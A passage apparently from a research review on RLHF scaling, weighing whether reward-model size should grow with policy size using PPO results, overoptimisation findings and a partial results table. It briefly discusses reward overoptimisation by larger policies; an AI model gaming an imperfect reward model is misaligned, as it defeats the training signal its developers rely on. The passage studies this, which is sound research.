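| 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |

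PPO slightly hurt the 7B policy but improved the 34B one by 5.8 points. In Hou's study, larger policies trained with a fixed 32B reward model gained less than smaller ones. We would expect this contrast if an imperfect reward limits large policies. But the two studies used different tasks and models, and *CodeScaler*'s runs with test results showed the opposite trend.

Other evidence suggests that the reward model and policy needn't grow in proportion. Gao's larger policy overoptimised at nearly the same KL divergence as the smaller one, although Raychev's larger policies sometimes peaked after fewer training steps. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy. Swamy's small reward models did almost as well as large ones on short summaries, so the right size depends on the task.

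There is therefore little support for a fixed ratio of reward-model size to policy size. When developers enlarge a policy, they can have people or a stronger judge label a sample of its new answers, including answers to harmful prompts, and test the existing reward model on them. If the reward model makes more errors on these answers than it did on the smaller policy's, that is a direct reason to enlarge it or train it on comparisons of the new policy's answers.
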